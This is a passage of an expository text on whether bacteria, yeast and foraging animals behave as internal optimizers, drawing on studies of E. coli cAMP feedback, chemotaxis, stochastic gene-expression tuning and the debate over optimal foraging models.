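A different signal, cyclic AMP (*cAMP*), controls the enzymes for using carbon sources such as sugars. It activates a protein, CRP, that switches on hundreds of genes, many of them for taking in and breaking down these foods. Carbon compounds inside the cell reduce cAMP, so the cell makes more of the enzymes that replenish these compounds when they run low and fewer when they accumulate.

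Towbin, Korem and colleagues (2017), in *Optimality and sub-optimality in a bacterial growth law*, tested whether this feedback maximizes growth. They first confirmed the growth law in normal *E. coli* on 12 carbon sources. Growth rate fell roughly linearly as CRP activity rose, with ribose as an outlier. Then they deleted the genes for the enzymes that make and break down cAMP, so that the level of carbon in the cell could no longer affect the level of cAMP. They added cAMP to the medium in ten amounts, including none, and tracked CRP activity with a fluorescent protein. For each carbon source, this gave them a curve of growth rate against CRP activity, on which they could mark where normal cells settle.

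On lactose, the curve had a single peak. With too little CRP activity, cells could not take in enough carbon. With too much, they had too little room for ribosomes, and the surplus enzymes may have been toxic. Normal cells grew within 3% of the peak rate. The researchers then added various doses of a substance that blocks the lactose transporter. Growth slowed, normal cells raised their CRP activity, and the peak also shifted towards higher CRP activity, so the cells stayed close to it at every dose. They also stayed close when a mutation made them overproduce the lactose enzymes. From these results alone, one might infer that the cell was working out the best allocation afresh each time.

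On four of seven other carbon sources (glucose, sorbitol, arabinose and maltotriose), normal cells came within 5% of the best growth rate. On the remaining three (pyruvate, glycerol and galactose), reducing CRP activity raised the growth rate by 20% to 100%. The cells had obeyed the growth law on all seven, so obeying it does not guarantee the fastest growth. The glycerol result fits the evolution experiments in which selection more than doubled the growth rate, since Towbin and colleagues note that strains evolved on glycerol have reduced cAMP.

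### Why the rule works for lactose

The researchers explained the difference with a model. Let C be the share of protein that CRP controls, 1 − C the share that goes to ribosomes, and x the level of carbon compounds inside the cell. Uptake is proportional to C and to the quality of the food, s, but falls as x builds up, reaching half its maximum when x = k. The ribosomes work faster as x rises, and they too reach half their top speed at x = k. If we set that top speed to 1, uptake equals use when

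s·C·k/(k + x) = (1 − C)·x/(k + x)

so x/k = s·C/(1 − C). Putting this back into the right-hand side gives the growth rate for any choice of C:

growth = s·C·(1 − C)/(s·C + 1 − C)

It is greatest when C/(1 − C) = 1/√s. The cell does not calculate this. Its feedback merely lowers C as x rises, according to

C = k/(k + x)

which we can rewrite as x/k = (1 − C)/C. But x/k also equals s·C/(1 − C), and the two can be equal only if C/(1 − C) = 1/√s. The feedback therefore arrives at the best C for every food, even though s does not appear in the rule. For s = 1 it gives C = 1/2, and for s = 4 it gives C = 1/3.

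This depends on two conditions. The level k must be the same where carbon inhibits uptake, where it speeds up the ribosomes, and where it suppresses cAMP. The amount of enzymes for the food must also be proportional to CRP activity. Lactose comes close to meeting both conditions. Pyruvate and glycerol fail the second because the cell makes some of their enzymes even without CRP activity, so on these foods it would do better with less CRP activity than the feedback provides. Galactose also fails the second, because the cell makes more of its enzymes at intermediate levels of cAMP than at high levels.

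Towbin and colleagues confirmed this explanation with genetic interventions. They gave cells an extra set of sorbitol genes that could be switched on without CRP. With the extra genes off, the cells' normal control was nearly optimal. Switching them on raised the highest achievable growth rate, but reaching it required less CRP activity than the cells set for themselves. The researchers also repaired the control of galactose by deleting *galS*, the gene for a repressor that causes the galactose enzymes to decline at high cAMP, after which the cells' own CRP activity was close to optimal. Both changes altered only how the amount of certain enzymes depended on the signal, without giving the cell a new way to compare alternatives.

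Evidence conflicts on whether ppGpp is equally well tuned. Towbin and colleagues found that deleting *relA*, the gene for one of the enzymes that make ppGpp, sped up growth on pyruvate, galactose and glycerol, and that ppGpp was not at its best level even on lactose. Zhu and Dai deleted the same gene in another laboratory strain and found no difference in growth, so the poor tuning may be limited to some strains.

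### Glucose with a poor nitrogen source

*E. coli* usually grows faster on glucose than on any other sugar, and consumes it first when several are available. Bacteria also need nitrogen, which laboratories normally provide as ammonia. In *Glucose becomes one of the worst carbon sources for E.coli*, Bren, Park and colleagues (2016) replaced the ammonia with a single amino acid. When the amino acid was arginine, glutamate or proline, cells of a laboratory strain grew more slowly on glucose than on any of the eight other carbon sources tested. Of 94 wild strains, about 20 had the same problem with arginine, and about 60 with glutamate or proline.

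These nitrogen sources provide a revaluation test because they make glucose worth less than other foods. When Bren and colleagues gave cells a little glucose, plenty of maltotriose, and arginine for nitrogen, the cells still ate the glucose first. They grew at 0.24 per hour on it and sped up to 0.36 only after it ran out. Eating glucose first makes sense with ammonia, where the growth rates were 0.86 on glucose and 0.37 on maltotriose.

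The cause appears to be a misleading signal. When nitrogen is scarce, the cell cannot convert enough of the compound α-ketoglutarate into amino acids. On arginine, its level rose more than tenfold. α-Ketoglutarate suppresses the production of cAMP, and CRP activity was about 30 times lower than on ammonia. Adding cAMP to the medium made cells grow over 40% faster with arginine and over 80% faster with glutamate or proline. Even a substance that hinders glucose uptake sped up growth, by 81% with proline and 66% with glutamate. Both treatments slowed growth on ammonia.

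Glucose with arginine does not seem a harder problem than lactose with a blocked transporter, since the cell could grow much faster on it just by changing its level of cAMP, a molecule it can already make. The cell copes with the blocked transporter because the blockage lowers the carbon level that controls cAMP, but it fails with arginine because something other than a surplus of food has suppressed cAMP. An internal optimizer could also receive misleading signals, but one that compared growth rates should not miss an 80% improvement.

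Bacteria also respond suboptimally to antibiotics that block DNA synthesis. Bollenbach, Quan and colleagues (2009), in *Nonoptimal Microbial Response to Antibiotics Underlies Suppressive Drug Interactions*, found that blocking DNA synthesis has no direct effect on the genes for ribosomes, so the cell goes on making too much protein for its DNA. Removing up to six of the cell's seven sets of ribosomal RNA genes improved growth and survival. The excess protein also explains why adding an antibiotic that hinders protein synthesis can help bacteria grow in the presence of the first drug. Bren and colleagues describe this control of ribosomes as a lookup table, because it depends on the medium and not on the cell's actual growth rate.

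A survey of the whole cell supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. In *Proteome efficiency of metabolic pathways in Escherichia coli*, Hu, Schroeder and Lercher (2023) calculated the least protein that cells would need for their observed growth on 14 carbon sources. The measured amounts of protein-synthesis machinery differed from the calculated amounts by a factor of only 1.35 on average. But 92% of the transporter protein, by mass, was of kinds absent from the calculated minimum. Hu and colleagues suggest that the cell can regulate protein synthesis with a single sensor of demand but would need a great many sensors to track every possible food.

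The transporter figures are rough, because researchers have measured the speeds of only 24 of the 774 transport reactions in the model. Tracking many foods also requires more sensors and is arguably a harder problem. The experiments with sorbitol and galactose separate these two explanations better, because the food stayed the same and changing the wiring was enough to create or remove an error.

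### Slow growth as preparation

A defender of optimality can reply that growth on one constant food is the wrong measure. Just as slightly inefficient fluxes may make it easier to change diets, proteins that a cell does not need yet may help it when its food changes or runs out. The best evidence comes from Mukherjee, Chang and colleagues (2024, *Plasticity of growth laws tunes resource allocation strategies in bacteria*), who studied growth on mannose, one of the poorest foods for *E. coli*. They changed the genetic switches for the mannose transporter and a mannose-processing enzyme so that the cells made more of both, and deleted a gene that would have interfered. The altered strain grew as fast on mannose as normal cells do on glucose. In the two-sector model, this means that b for mannose had been low because the cells made too little of the right proteins, not because the chemistry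 limited them.

But the altered strain had lost several abilities. Normal cells that have been growing on mannose can switch to acetate almost at once, survive starvation fairly well and spread quickly across soft agar. The altered cells took hours to switch, and survived and spread no better than normal cells grown on glucose. Adding cAMP to the mannose medium improved all three abilities but slowed growth. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that a poor food signals that conditions may soon change, and that the growth rate on each food has evolved accordingly. They caution that their results do not establish this as the reason normal cells grow slowly on mannose.

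If the toy cell prepares for absent foods by reserving half of its food-processing proteins for them, b halves, and the best possible growth rate drops from 1.0 to 0.67 on good food and from 0.4 to 0.22 on poor food, losses of 33% and 44%. A more detailed model in *Evolutionary learning of microbial populations in partially predictable environments* (2025) also implies that such a reserve causes a larger proportional loss when growth is slow. If real cells keep their largest reserves on poor food, they do so where the proportional loss is greatest, and the eventual benefit would have to be large.

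The reply is more plausible for some failures than for others. Towbin and colleagues point out that the odd control of the galactose genes lets the cell switch them on faster, and that making some pyruvate enzymes without CRP activity helps it consume pyruvate along with other foods. Adding pyruvate did speed up growth on lactose. For glucose with arginine, Bren and colleagues looked for a hidden benefit and found none. Extra cAMP made the cells grow faster and survive hydrogen peroxide better, and it did not reduce the final population size. They consider the slow growth a "bug" that has persisted because *E. coli* may rarely encounter glucose with a single poor source of nitrogen. This is a different defence, because it accepts that the response is not the best and explains why selection has not found a better one.

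If any shortfall can count as preparation for something, nobody could ever show that a cell is not optimal, a complaint that also arises over foraging animals. To be testable, the reply has to specify which changes the cell is preparing for and how often they occur. Researchers could then grow normal cells and an altered strain together under different schedules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the altered strain grows at 0.8 per hour on mannose and the normal one at 0.4, but that after a switch to acetate the altered strain pauses for four hours while the normal one grows at 0.3. A population that grows at rate r for t hours multiplies by e^(r·t). If the mannose lasts for T hours, the strains break even when

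0.8·T = 0.4·T + 0.3·4

which gives T = 3. The normal strain wins if mannose usually runs out sooner than that, and the altered strain wins if it lasts longer. A fair test would include starvation and movement too, and would take its schedule from measurements of the gut or another natural habitat, made without reference to how fast the bacteria grow. If the altered strain still won under realistic schedules, preparation could not explain the slow growth of normal cells.

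## Chemotaxis, anticipation and trial and error in single cells

Some bacteria prepare for a particular change before it comes. When *E. coli* passes through a mammal's gut, it encounters the sugar lactose first and another sugar, maltose, about three hours later, according to *Evolutionary ecology meets the antibiotic crisis*. Mitchell (2009), in *Adaptive Environmental Conditioning*, found that lactose switches on the genes for using maltose as well as those for using lactose, so the cell is ready for maltose before encountering it. This looks like foresight, while other single cells seem to experiment. Bacteria try out directions as they swim towards food, and yeast may try out levels of gene expression. To tell whether any of these cells is an internal optimizer, we need to know what it varies, what it compares, and where it keeps the criterion for choosing.

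### Preparing for the next food

The overlap between the two sets of genes might have been accidental, so Mitchell tested whether it looked like an adaptation. Cells exposed to lactose first grew better on maltose, but exposure to maltose first did not help them grow on lactose. Other sugars did not prepare cells for maltose. The early response also turned out to have a disadvantage. When strains evolved in the laboratory on lactose alone, they stopped switching on the maltose genes in advance, after 500 generations according to National Geographic's *Microcosm Week*.

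Preparing for maltose helps a cell only if maltose follows lactose often enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that making the maltose proteins early reduces a cell's growth by 1 unit but adds 5 units if maltose arrives. If maltose arrives with probability p, the average gain is 5p − 1, so preparing is worthwhile when p is above 1/5. Nothing in the cell estimates p, so if maltose stops arriving, the cell will go on responding to lactose as its ancestors did. The response will disappear only as mutants without it take over. Mitchell compares the response to Pavlov's conditioning of dogs, but a dog that keeps hearing the bell without getting food stops salivating within its own lifetime, whereas *E. coli* gains and loses its response over many generations, through natural selection.

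Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008), in *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, described apparent anticipation in *E. coli*. A bacterium that enters a mammal's mouth warms up at once and runs short of oxygen later, in the gut. When the researchers warmed *E. coli* from 25 °C to 37 °C, the cells turned down their genes for respiring with oxygen, even though oxygen was plentiful. Across the genome, the response to warming correlated at 0.39 with the response to a loss of oxygen. The researchers then reversed the natural pattern, so that oxygen rose 40 minutes after the temperature did. In fewer than 100 generations, growth in the warm, oxygen-rich phase sped up by more than 50%, and the correlation fell to 0.06. The link between the two responses was therefore not chemically necessary, though it may have evolved in a habitat other than the gut.

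Even complicated predictions don't require much machinery. In simulations by Tagkopoulos and colleagues, food became available some time after either of two signals, but not when both occurred together. One simulated cell evolved a network that made its food-harvesting protein at the right times, and only 11 of the network's 31 links were essential. The delay between signal and response came from the time one protein took to break down.

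Anticipation may also be uncommon. *Indirect and suboptimal control of gene expression is widespread in bacteria* describes a search for it in another species, *Shewanella oneidensis*, across 203 pairs of conditions, only two of which gave a significant result. In the clearer one, cells growing on amino acids switched on genes for taking up peptides, short chains of amino acids, probably because they could not distinguish the two foods. New associations do not evolve reliably either. Mitchell exposed *E. coli* to maltose and then heat for three months, and the cells became more resistant to heat but did not evolve to use maltose as a cue for it. Yeast did evolve a new association in an experiment that the Institute for Systems Biology describes in *New Study on How Microbes Learn to Predict the Future*. Within as few as 50 generations, they evolved to use caffeine as a cue for a toxin, through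 mutations that rewired their gene regulation.

### Run and tumble

A swimming bacterium does more of the selecting itself. *E. coli* moves towards higher concentrations of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, by *chemotaxis*. It alternates between runs, in which it swims fairly straight, and tumbles, which turn it in a random direction. It delays the next tumble if the concentration has been rising, but it does not steer. For this reason, *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* calls "chemokinesis" the more accurate name.

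Because the cell is so small, it would learn little by comparing the concentrations at its two ends. Instead, it compares the present with the recent past. Attractant molecules bind to receptors and reduce the activity of an enzyme, CheA, that promotes tumbling. If the concentration goes up and stays up, CheA's activity drops quickly and then returns to its earlier level over several seconds. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2025), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, describe this with a model that amounts to

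activity = baseline − G × (short average − long average)

where both averages are of the rate at which molecules reach the receptors, and G is the strength of the response. The short average covers a fraction of a second and the long one about 7 seconds. At a constant concentration they are equal and the activity stays at its baseline. If the rate climbs steadily by 1 unit per second, the long average falls about 7 units behind, so the activity settles about 7G below the baseline. The starting concentration drops out, except that G itself gets smaller at high concentrations.

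A small difference in the length of runs is enough to carry the cell up the gradient, without the cell ever representing the other places it might have gone. For example, a cell might swim along a line at 20 micrometres per second and be equally likely to go up or down the gradient after each tumble. If its upward runs last 1.2 seconds on average and its downward runs 0.8 seconds, an average upward run takes it 24 micrometres up and an average downward run takes it 16 micrometres down. Ignoring the time spent tumbling, it climbs at an average of 4 micrometres per second, a fifth of its swimming speed.

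In 2021, Mattingly and colleagues estimated that a typical cell in a centimetre-long gradient gets about 0.01 bits of information per second on whether conditions are improving. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so the cell needs about 100 seconds to get one. It still climbs the gradient at nearly the highest speed that any strategy could achieve with that much information.

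*E. coli* gets far less information about its surroundings than physics allows, although biologists had widely believed that it came close to the limit. There is a limit because molecules reach the receptors at random, so even a perfect sensor would be somewhat uncertain about the concentration. Mattingly and colleagues measured swimming and CheA activity at three concentrations of aspartate. In shallow gradients, the cells got at most about 1.4% of the information that the arriving molecules carried. The figure rose to about 10% in the steepest gradient, mainly because a perfect sensor would gain little more information there. Most of the loss came from noise in the cell's own signalling. Chemotaxis is therefore nearly optimal given the sensor the cell has, but far from what a cell could achieve with the best physically possible sensor. Similarly, *E. coli* can make the best use of the food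 it takes up while taking it up more slowly than it could.

The criterion is also narrow. If an attractant lost its value as food, this circuit would not detect the change, and the cell would keep climbing its gradient.

### Finding a good state without a sensor

Chemotaxis needs a receptor for the attractant, but cells may also be able to improve their gene expression in conditions for which they have no sensor. Kashiwagi, Urabe and colleagues (2006), in *Adaptive Response of a Gene Network to Environmental Changes*, built an artificial switch in *E. coli* from two groups of genes, each of which made a protein that shut off the other group. The first group also made an enzyme that produces the amino acid glutamine, and the second made an enzyme that protects against the drug trimethoprim. When the researchers slowed growth with an antibiotic, the switch had two *attractors*, which are patterns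 of gene expression that a cell returns to after a small disturbance.

In a medium that favoured neither state, cells went to one or the other at random. Without glutamine, most went to the state that makes it, and with trimethoprim, most went to the protected state. Between half an hour and two hours after the loss of glutamine, the strongly glutamine-making group gained about 15 million cells per litre while the others lost 12 million, so most of the change came from cells switching, rather than from cells that had entered the right state by chance outgrowing the rest. To test whether a hidden signal ran from the nutrients to the switch, the researchers exchanged the two enzymes' genes and left the rest of the circuit unchanged. Cells then turned on the opposite group of genes in each medium, as their needs required.

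Kashiwagi and colleagues explain this by a difference in stability. In their model, expression changes according to

change in expression = regulation + noise

and the regulation term, which pulls the cell towards an attractor, gets stronger as the cell becomes more active. In the wrong state the cell is starved and sluggish, so the pull is weak and noise soon knocks it out. In the right state the pull is strong and the cell stays. This is *attractor selection*. It requires no memory of earlier states and no comparison between them, just as a person who sleeps badly in every bed but one will spend most nights in that one without ranking the beds. Furusawa and Kaneko (2008), in *A Generic Mechanism for Adaptive Growth Rate Regulation*, argue that the same thing should happen in any growing cell with noisy gene expression. The experiment itself used an artificial circuit, though, and Kashiwagi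 and colleagues could not say how much the faster growth of well-adapted cells contributed after the first few hours.

### Yeast with a gene they cannot regulate

Freddolino, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic tuning of gene expression enables cellular adaptation*, propose a mechanism closer to a search. They took yeast that lacked the gene *URA3*, which yeast need to grow without uracil, a component of RNA. They put the gene back under the control of a mostly random stretch of DNA, from which they had removed every recognizable site where the cell's regulatory proteins could bind, so the cells had no evolved way to turn the gene up. They then took away the uracil and added an inhibitor of the *URA3* enzyme, so the cells had to make more of the enzyme.

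Most cells stopped dividing after a day. Over the following days and weeks, about one in a thousand began to grow and founded a colony, with *URA3* expression high throughout. With other control sequences, the proportion ranged from one in ten to one in 100,000.

The researchers ruled out several ordinary explanations. The yeast carried two copies of each chromosome, with *URA3* on one copy and a gene of no use in this medium at the same place on the other. In some strains, both genes had the same control sequence. *URA3* expression rose well above that of the other gene, whereas a signal acting through the shared sequence should have raised both. Cells in the top 1% for initial *URA3* expression formed colonies at much the same rate as the rest, so the colonies did not come mainly from cells that happened to start with high expression. Mutation was the most serious alternative, but the cells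 drifted back towards their original state after growing with uracil again, which mutants should not do. In seven of eight lines, sequencing near *URA3* found no mutation common enough to explain the growth. The eighth had a second copy of the gene.

Freddolino and colleagues suggest that each gene follows a rule:

ΔE(now) = k · sgn(ΔF · ΔE(before)) + noise

Here ΔE is a change in the gene's expression, ΔF is the change in the cell's overall health, k is the size of a step, and sgn keeps only the sign. Expression rises when the product of the two changes is positive and falls when it is negative, so it keeps moving in the same direction if health improved and reverses if health got worse. The rule works in simulation even when it governs 1,000 genes at once and they all share a single health signal. Changes in the other 999 genes often push a gene's expression the wrong way, but the gene's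 own effect on health makes steps in the right direction more likely, and over many steps all the genes approach their best levels. The researchers compare this to gradient descent.

The cell would need a record of each gene's last change. *Histones*, the proteins that DNA winds around, could provide one, because they pick up chemical marks when a gene is active. Deleting *GCN5*, a gene for an enzyme that adds such marks, almost abolished the effect. After ten days, cells without the gene had formed 100 to 1,000 times fewer colonies than normal cells, and a tenfold difference in survival could explain only part of that gap. Deleting a different gene, which helps assemble histones onto DNA, made colonies appear more than ten times as often. The health signal might come from mTOR, a pathway that responds to nutrients, energy and stress, but nobody has shown that it does.

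The main weakness is the lack of direct evidence that a cell's health feeds back on the gene. In the reviews that eLife published with Freddolino and colleagues' paper, one referee praised the idea but asked for this evidence. The researchers responded by filming individual cells. Those with more *URA3* were more likely to divide, and *URA3* kept rising relative to the control gene in lineages that had been dividing for longer. They argue that only their model predicts this continued rise. But daughters inherit high expression and divide faster because of it, so selection among them could produce some of the same trend. Selection is a less likely explanation for their result with a low dose of inhibitor, because the needed copy rose within three to four hours, which leaves little time for selection to act.

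An earlier case also calls for caution. Another laboratory put an essential yeast gene under the wrong control, and the cells adapted within about ten generations. *Collective Dynamics of Gene Expression in Cell Populations* describes that laboratory's conclusion that selection was not responsible, but Freddolino and colleagues note that later work traced the adaptation mainly to mutations. Their own evidence against mutation is stronger because the change they observed reverses. Their group has since reported a reversible adaptation of this kind in human cells exposed to a chemotherapy drug, in *Adaptation by stochastic tuning of gene expression in mammalian cells*.

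### Which of these cells are optimizers?

| Behaviour | What varies | What the cell compares | Where the criterion lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Nothing, within one cell's life | Nothing | In natural selection, which built the response |
| Chemotaxis | Swimming direction | Present and recent concentration | In the link from receptors to tumbling |
| Attractor selection | Gene expression | Nothing | In the effect of the cell's activity on its stability |
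| Stochastic tuning, as proposed | Gene expression | Present and recent health | In a health signal that nobody has identified |

Anticipation does not meet any definition that requires the cell itself to select. Chemotaxis meets a loose definition, which requires only that a system generate alternatives and favour the better ones, because tumbles supply new directions and the cell spends longer on those that go well. However, the cell only compares two moments on the same path and abandons that path when it tumbles, so it never keeps one direction because it was better than another. Chemotaxis does not meet the strict definition from Hubinger and colleagues, which requires a search over candidates and an explicitly represented objective. Attractor selection meets the loose definition only if leaving a state less often counts as favouring it, and it does not meet the strict one because nothing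 represents the objective.

Stochastic tuning would easily pass the loose definition. It would arguably pass the strict one too, because the health signal would represent an objective and the cell would search possible expression levels for ones that raise it. The yeast cell has to try each level to find out how good it is, which is a reason to deny that it plans, but Hubinger and colleagues' definition does not require a search to evaluate options before trying them.

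All this depends on whether yeast follow the proposed rule. A process more like attractor selection might also lead them to high *URA3* expression, and *Epigenetic Ratchet* (Himeoka and Kaneko, 2020) proposes another route that combines noise with lasting changes to gene regulation. To distinguish the tuning rule from simple attractor selection, researchers could bring two groups of cells to the same level of *URA3* expression, one from below and one from above, and then improve the health of both by some unrelated means. Expression should keep rising in the first group and falling in the second if the cells follow the tuning rule, whereas how they reached that level should make no difference under attractor selection.

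## Foraging animals and the dispute over optimality models

A bird eating berries in a bush has to decide when to move on. The longer it stays, the fewer berries remain and the more slowly it eats, but it eats nothing while it flies to the next bush. Ecologists call such a bush a *patch*. In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov worked out when an animal should leave a patch to gain food at the highest average rate. This result, the *marginal value theorem*, became central to *optimal foraging theory*, which assumes that natural selection has made animals efficient at finding food. Biologists have argued ever since about what it means when such a model fits or fails to fit an animal's behaviour.

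### When to leave a patch

Suppose that an animal gets 10t/(t + 4) units of food from a patch in t minutes. It gets 5 units in the first 4 minutes, and could never get more than 10. If the trip between patches takes T minutes, its average rate over a trip and a stay is

10t / [(t + 4)(t + T)]

Setting the derivative to zero gives t² = 4T, so the best stay is √(4T). With trips of 4 minutes, the animal should stay for 4 minutes, gaining 0.625 units per minute. With trips of 16 minutes, it should stay for 8 minutes, gaining 0.278 units per minute.

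More generally, by the theorem, the animal should leave when its current rate of gain falls to the best long-run average that its environment allows. In this example, the animal is gaining food at a rate of 40/(t + 4)² after t minutes. At 4 minutes this is 0.625, exactly the average for the whole cycle of travelling and feeding.

An animal that always stays for 4 minutes behaves optimally in the first environment, where nobody could tell it apart from one that had solved the equation. In the second, it gets 5 units every 20 minutes, or 0.25 per minute, which is still 90% of the best possible rate.

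Many tests of the marginal value theorem check only the direction of an effect. Stewart Calculus, for example, describes an experiment in which Cibula and Zimmerman changed the distances between flowers in natural populations. Bumblebees spent longer on each flower when the flowers were farther apart, as the theorem predicts. This result rules out a fixed visit length, but many suboptimal rules would also make the bees stay longer.

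### Rules of thumb

Biologists often call an animal's heuristics *rules of thumb*. Besides staying for a fixed time, an animal might leave whenever its feeding rate drops to a fixed threshold of 0.625. Or it might remember its average rate over its last trip and stay, and leave the next patch when its feeding rate drops to that average. All three rules give the same stay in the first environment, but different stays when conditions change.

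| Rule | Usual stay (minutes) | Stay in one patch with twice the food | Stays after trips lengthen to 16 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed stay | 4 | 4 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Fixed threshold | 4 | 7.3 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Last average | 4 | 7.3 | 4, 8.6, 8.0 |

After one adjustment, the animal that remembers its last average is within 0.2% of the best rate for the new environment. Its memory is an estimate of what it could gain by leaving, so in a loose sense it compares staying with going. But it never considers different lengths of stay, and its short memory can mislead it. After the unusually rich patch, it would leave the next ordinary one in under 2 minutes. Eliassen (2009) compared foragers that learn with those that have genetically fixed leaving rules, and found that learning is most efficient when chance has little effect on how often the animals encounter food.

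An experiment with starlings shows how a mistake can reveal the rule an animal uses. The birds had to work harder for each successive food item in a patch, and the length of the trips between patches varied unpredictably. To maximize its average rate of food intake, a bird should have taken the same amount after every trip, since the length of one trip didn't predict the length of the next. The starlings took more after a long trip than after a short one, and earlier trips had no effect. They seem to have relied on the latest trip instead of an average over many trips.

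Such a mistake can make little difference. If trips of 4 and 16 minutes are equally likely in the toy environment, the best stay is 6.3 minutes after either. A bird that stayed for 4 minutes after each short trip and 8 after each long trip would still achieve 97% of the best rate.

### Can an optimality model fail?

In an early review, *Optimal foraging*, Pyke, Pulliam and Charnov (1977) concluded that the available data supported the simple models reasonably well, though they expected the models to need much modification. Critics soon objected to how biologists made such modifications.

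In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), Gould and Lewontin attacked what they called the *adaptationist programme*, the habit of dividing an organism into traits and explaining each as an optimal design. Spandrels are the tapering spaces between the arches that support a dome. Any dome on rounded arches has them, but the mosaics in the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice fit so well that a visitor might think the architect had planned the building around them. Like spandrels, some useful traits may have begun as by-products.

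Gould and Lewontin's main complaint was that when one adaptive explanation fails, biologists simply look for another. In one of their examples, David Barash put a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs of mountain bluebirds, once before the females laid eggs and twice afterwards. The returning males were aggressive towards both the model and their mates the first time, but much less so later. Barash's explanation was that a male has more to fear from a rival before the eggs appear. Gould and Lewontin thought the males might just have learned that the model was a dummy, which Barash could have checked by showing it to other males for the first time after laying. When another group repeated the study with eastern bluebirds, the males never attacked their mates. That group suggested that replacement females might be scarcer in this species, which would make both results consistent with evolutionary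 theory.

Queller (1995) considered the case against adaptationism already answered, and called the article a polemic and a rhetorical masterpiece. One answer came from the biologist John Maynard Smith, who argued in 1978 that a modeller has to assume optimality and uses the model to test a hypothesis about what the behaviour is for. In 1990, Geoffrey Parker and Maynard Smith wrote that such models are meant to test our understanding of the constraints on evolution, not to demonstrate that selection produces optimal solutions. If a prediction fails, the modeller has probably misunderstood a constraint or the behaviour's function.

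Richard Cowie's 1977 study of great tits shows why this answer did not satisfy everyone. The birds stayed in each patch longer than the marginal value theorem predicted. Cowie had assumed that travelling and searching used about the same amount of energy. Once he allowed for a difference in energy use, the model's predictions no longer differed significantly from the data, and he concluded that the birds foraged optimally. Pierce and Ollason (1987), in *Eight Reasons Why Optimal Foraging Theory Is a Complete Waste of Time*, objected that Cowie should then have measured how much energy each activity used.

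The toy model shows why the measurement matters. Suppose that trips take 4 minutes and that each minute of travel uses c more units of energy than a minute in the patch. The best stay becomes

(40 + 16c)/(10 − 4c)

which is 4 minutes if c is 0 and 6 if c is 0.5. As c approaches 2.5, the best stay grows without limit, so a modeller who is free to choose c can make any stay longer than 4 minutes optimal. But the modeller could instead settle on 0.5 and then lengthen the trips to 16 minutes. The best stay would now be about 41 minutes, compared with 8 if travel had no extra cost. An animal that stayed for only 15 would refute the amended model.

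Pierce and Ollason had more fundamental objections. They argued that if an animal eats slowly because it is watching for predators, the modeller can redefine the activity as foraging while avoiding predators and call it optimal again. They also denied that evolution solves problems, because the animals and the problem change together. They pointed out that in two models of how animals might learn the best time to leave a food patch, behaviour would take infinitely long to converge on the optimum. They knew of no published test that unequivocally supported a foraging model, and they compared the repeated amendments to these models to the epicycles that astronomers added to circular orbits around the earth.

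Stephen Stearns and Paul Schmid-Hempel replied in the same issue that this critique attacked a straw man. They argued that fitness has a definite meaning in any particular model and that modellers understood constraints better than their critics acknowledged. But they accepted some of the criticisms of how researchers had analysed foraging.

The objection about learning is weak if the question is whether animals are close to the optimum, since an animal that never quite reaches the optimum may get within a fraction of a percent of it almost at once. The criticism of Cowie is stronger, because an amendment that rescues a model adds no support until someone tests it separately. However, researchers can do this by measuring the costs, as Pierce and Ollason themselves advise.

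### Near-optimal, selected or computed

Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, rejected the idea that modellers may simply assume optimality. They asked when a model's success shows that a trait is optimal, and not merely that selection was an important cause of it. Selection can be important without producing optimality. If the fittest animals are those with two different versions of a gene, selection strongly affects the population, but the population can never consist entirely of the fittest type because these animals do not breed true.

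Their test has two parts. The model's numerical predictions must fit the data by ordinary statistical standards, not just get the direction right. Individuals must also fit the predictions equally well, because their errors can cancel out in an average. In the toy environment with 4-minute trips, suppose half the animals always stay for 2 minutes and the other half for 6. The average stay is exactly optimal, but the first group earns 89% of the best rate and the second 96%.

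Orzack and Sober found only two sets of studies in evolutionary biology that let them make this distinction. One concerned the digger wasp *Sphex ichneumoneus*. A female can dig her own nest or enter one that another female has dug, and she makes about a dozen such decisions in her six weeks of life. In a New Hampshire population, the mix of digging and entering closely matched a model's prediction, and individual wasps did not differ significantly in the mix they used. Orzack and Sober concluded that nesting behaviour was optimal in this population.

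Even so, the wasps may not have calculated anything. The claims that behaviour is near-optimal, that natural selection explains it, and that the animal computes the best option each require different evidence. To establish the first, a biologist has to compare the animal's success with what the alternatives would have achieved. The second is about how the behaviour arose. A starling in a laboratory, for example, becomes efficient at pecking keys through learning, though selection presumably shaped its ability to learn. The third is about what happens inside the animal and, as with the bacterial feedback rules, it can be false when the other two are true.

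### The expert billiard player

The economist Milton Friedman defended models that ignore the mechanism in a 1953 essay. He argued that we could predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that the player knows the relevant mathematics, judges angles accurately and calculates very quickly, although nobody believes that players really do this. We can trust the predictions, he argued, because people who could not get essentially the same results would not be expert players.

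Friedman's argument is a good defence of using the model for prediction. It also shows why successful prediction is poor evidence that players calculate their shots. The model works because practice and competition have weeded out players who miss.

But the argument only covers conditions like those in which the player learned. On a table with unusually slow cloth, a player relying on practised feel would misjudge shots at first, while one who actually solved the equations could adjust at once. Psychologists look for the same kind of contrast in revaluation tests on rats.

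Behavioural ecologists have their own version of the as-if assumption. Fawcett, Hamblin and Giraldeau (2013), in *Exposing the behavioral gambit*, note that ecologists have long been willing to assume that genetics does not limit which traits can evolve, which is known as the *phenotypic gambit*. For flexible behaviour, ecologists also assume that learning and other psychological mechanisms do not prevent animals from behaving adaptively, which Fawcett and colleagues call the *behavioral gambit*. This second assumption fails for the starlings, since the theorem does not specify how many past trips an animal should remember, and the birds' memory affected what they did.

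One alternative is to ask which rules would evolve instead of which behaviour would be best. Frankenhuis (2019) observes that ecologists usually calculate the best sequence of decisions by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the final decision. This method predicts behaviour well in many contexts but is impractical for very complex environments. Frankenhuis recommends adding methods from reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can improve its behaviour through reward. Researchers can then study which simple rules perform well in complex environments, and how evolution and individual development each contribute to producing them.

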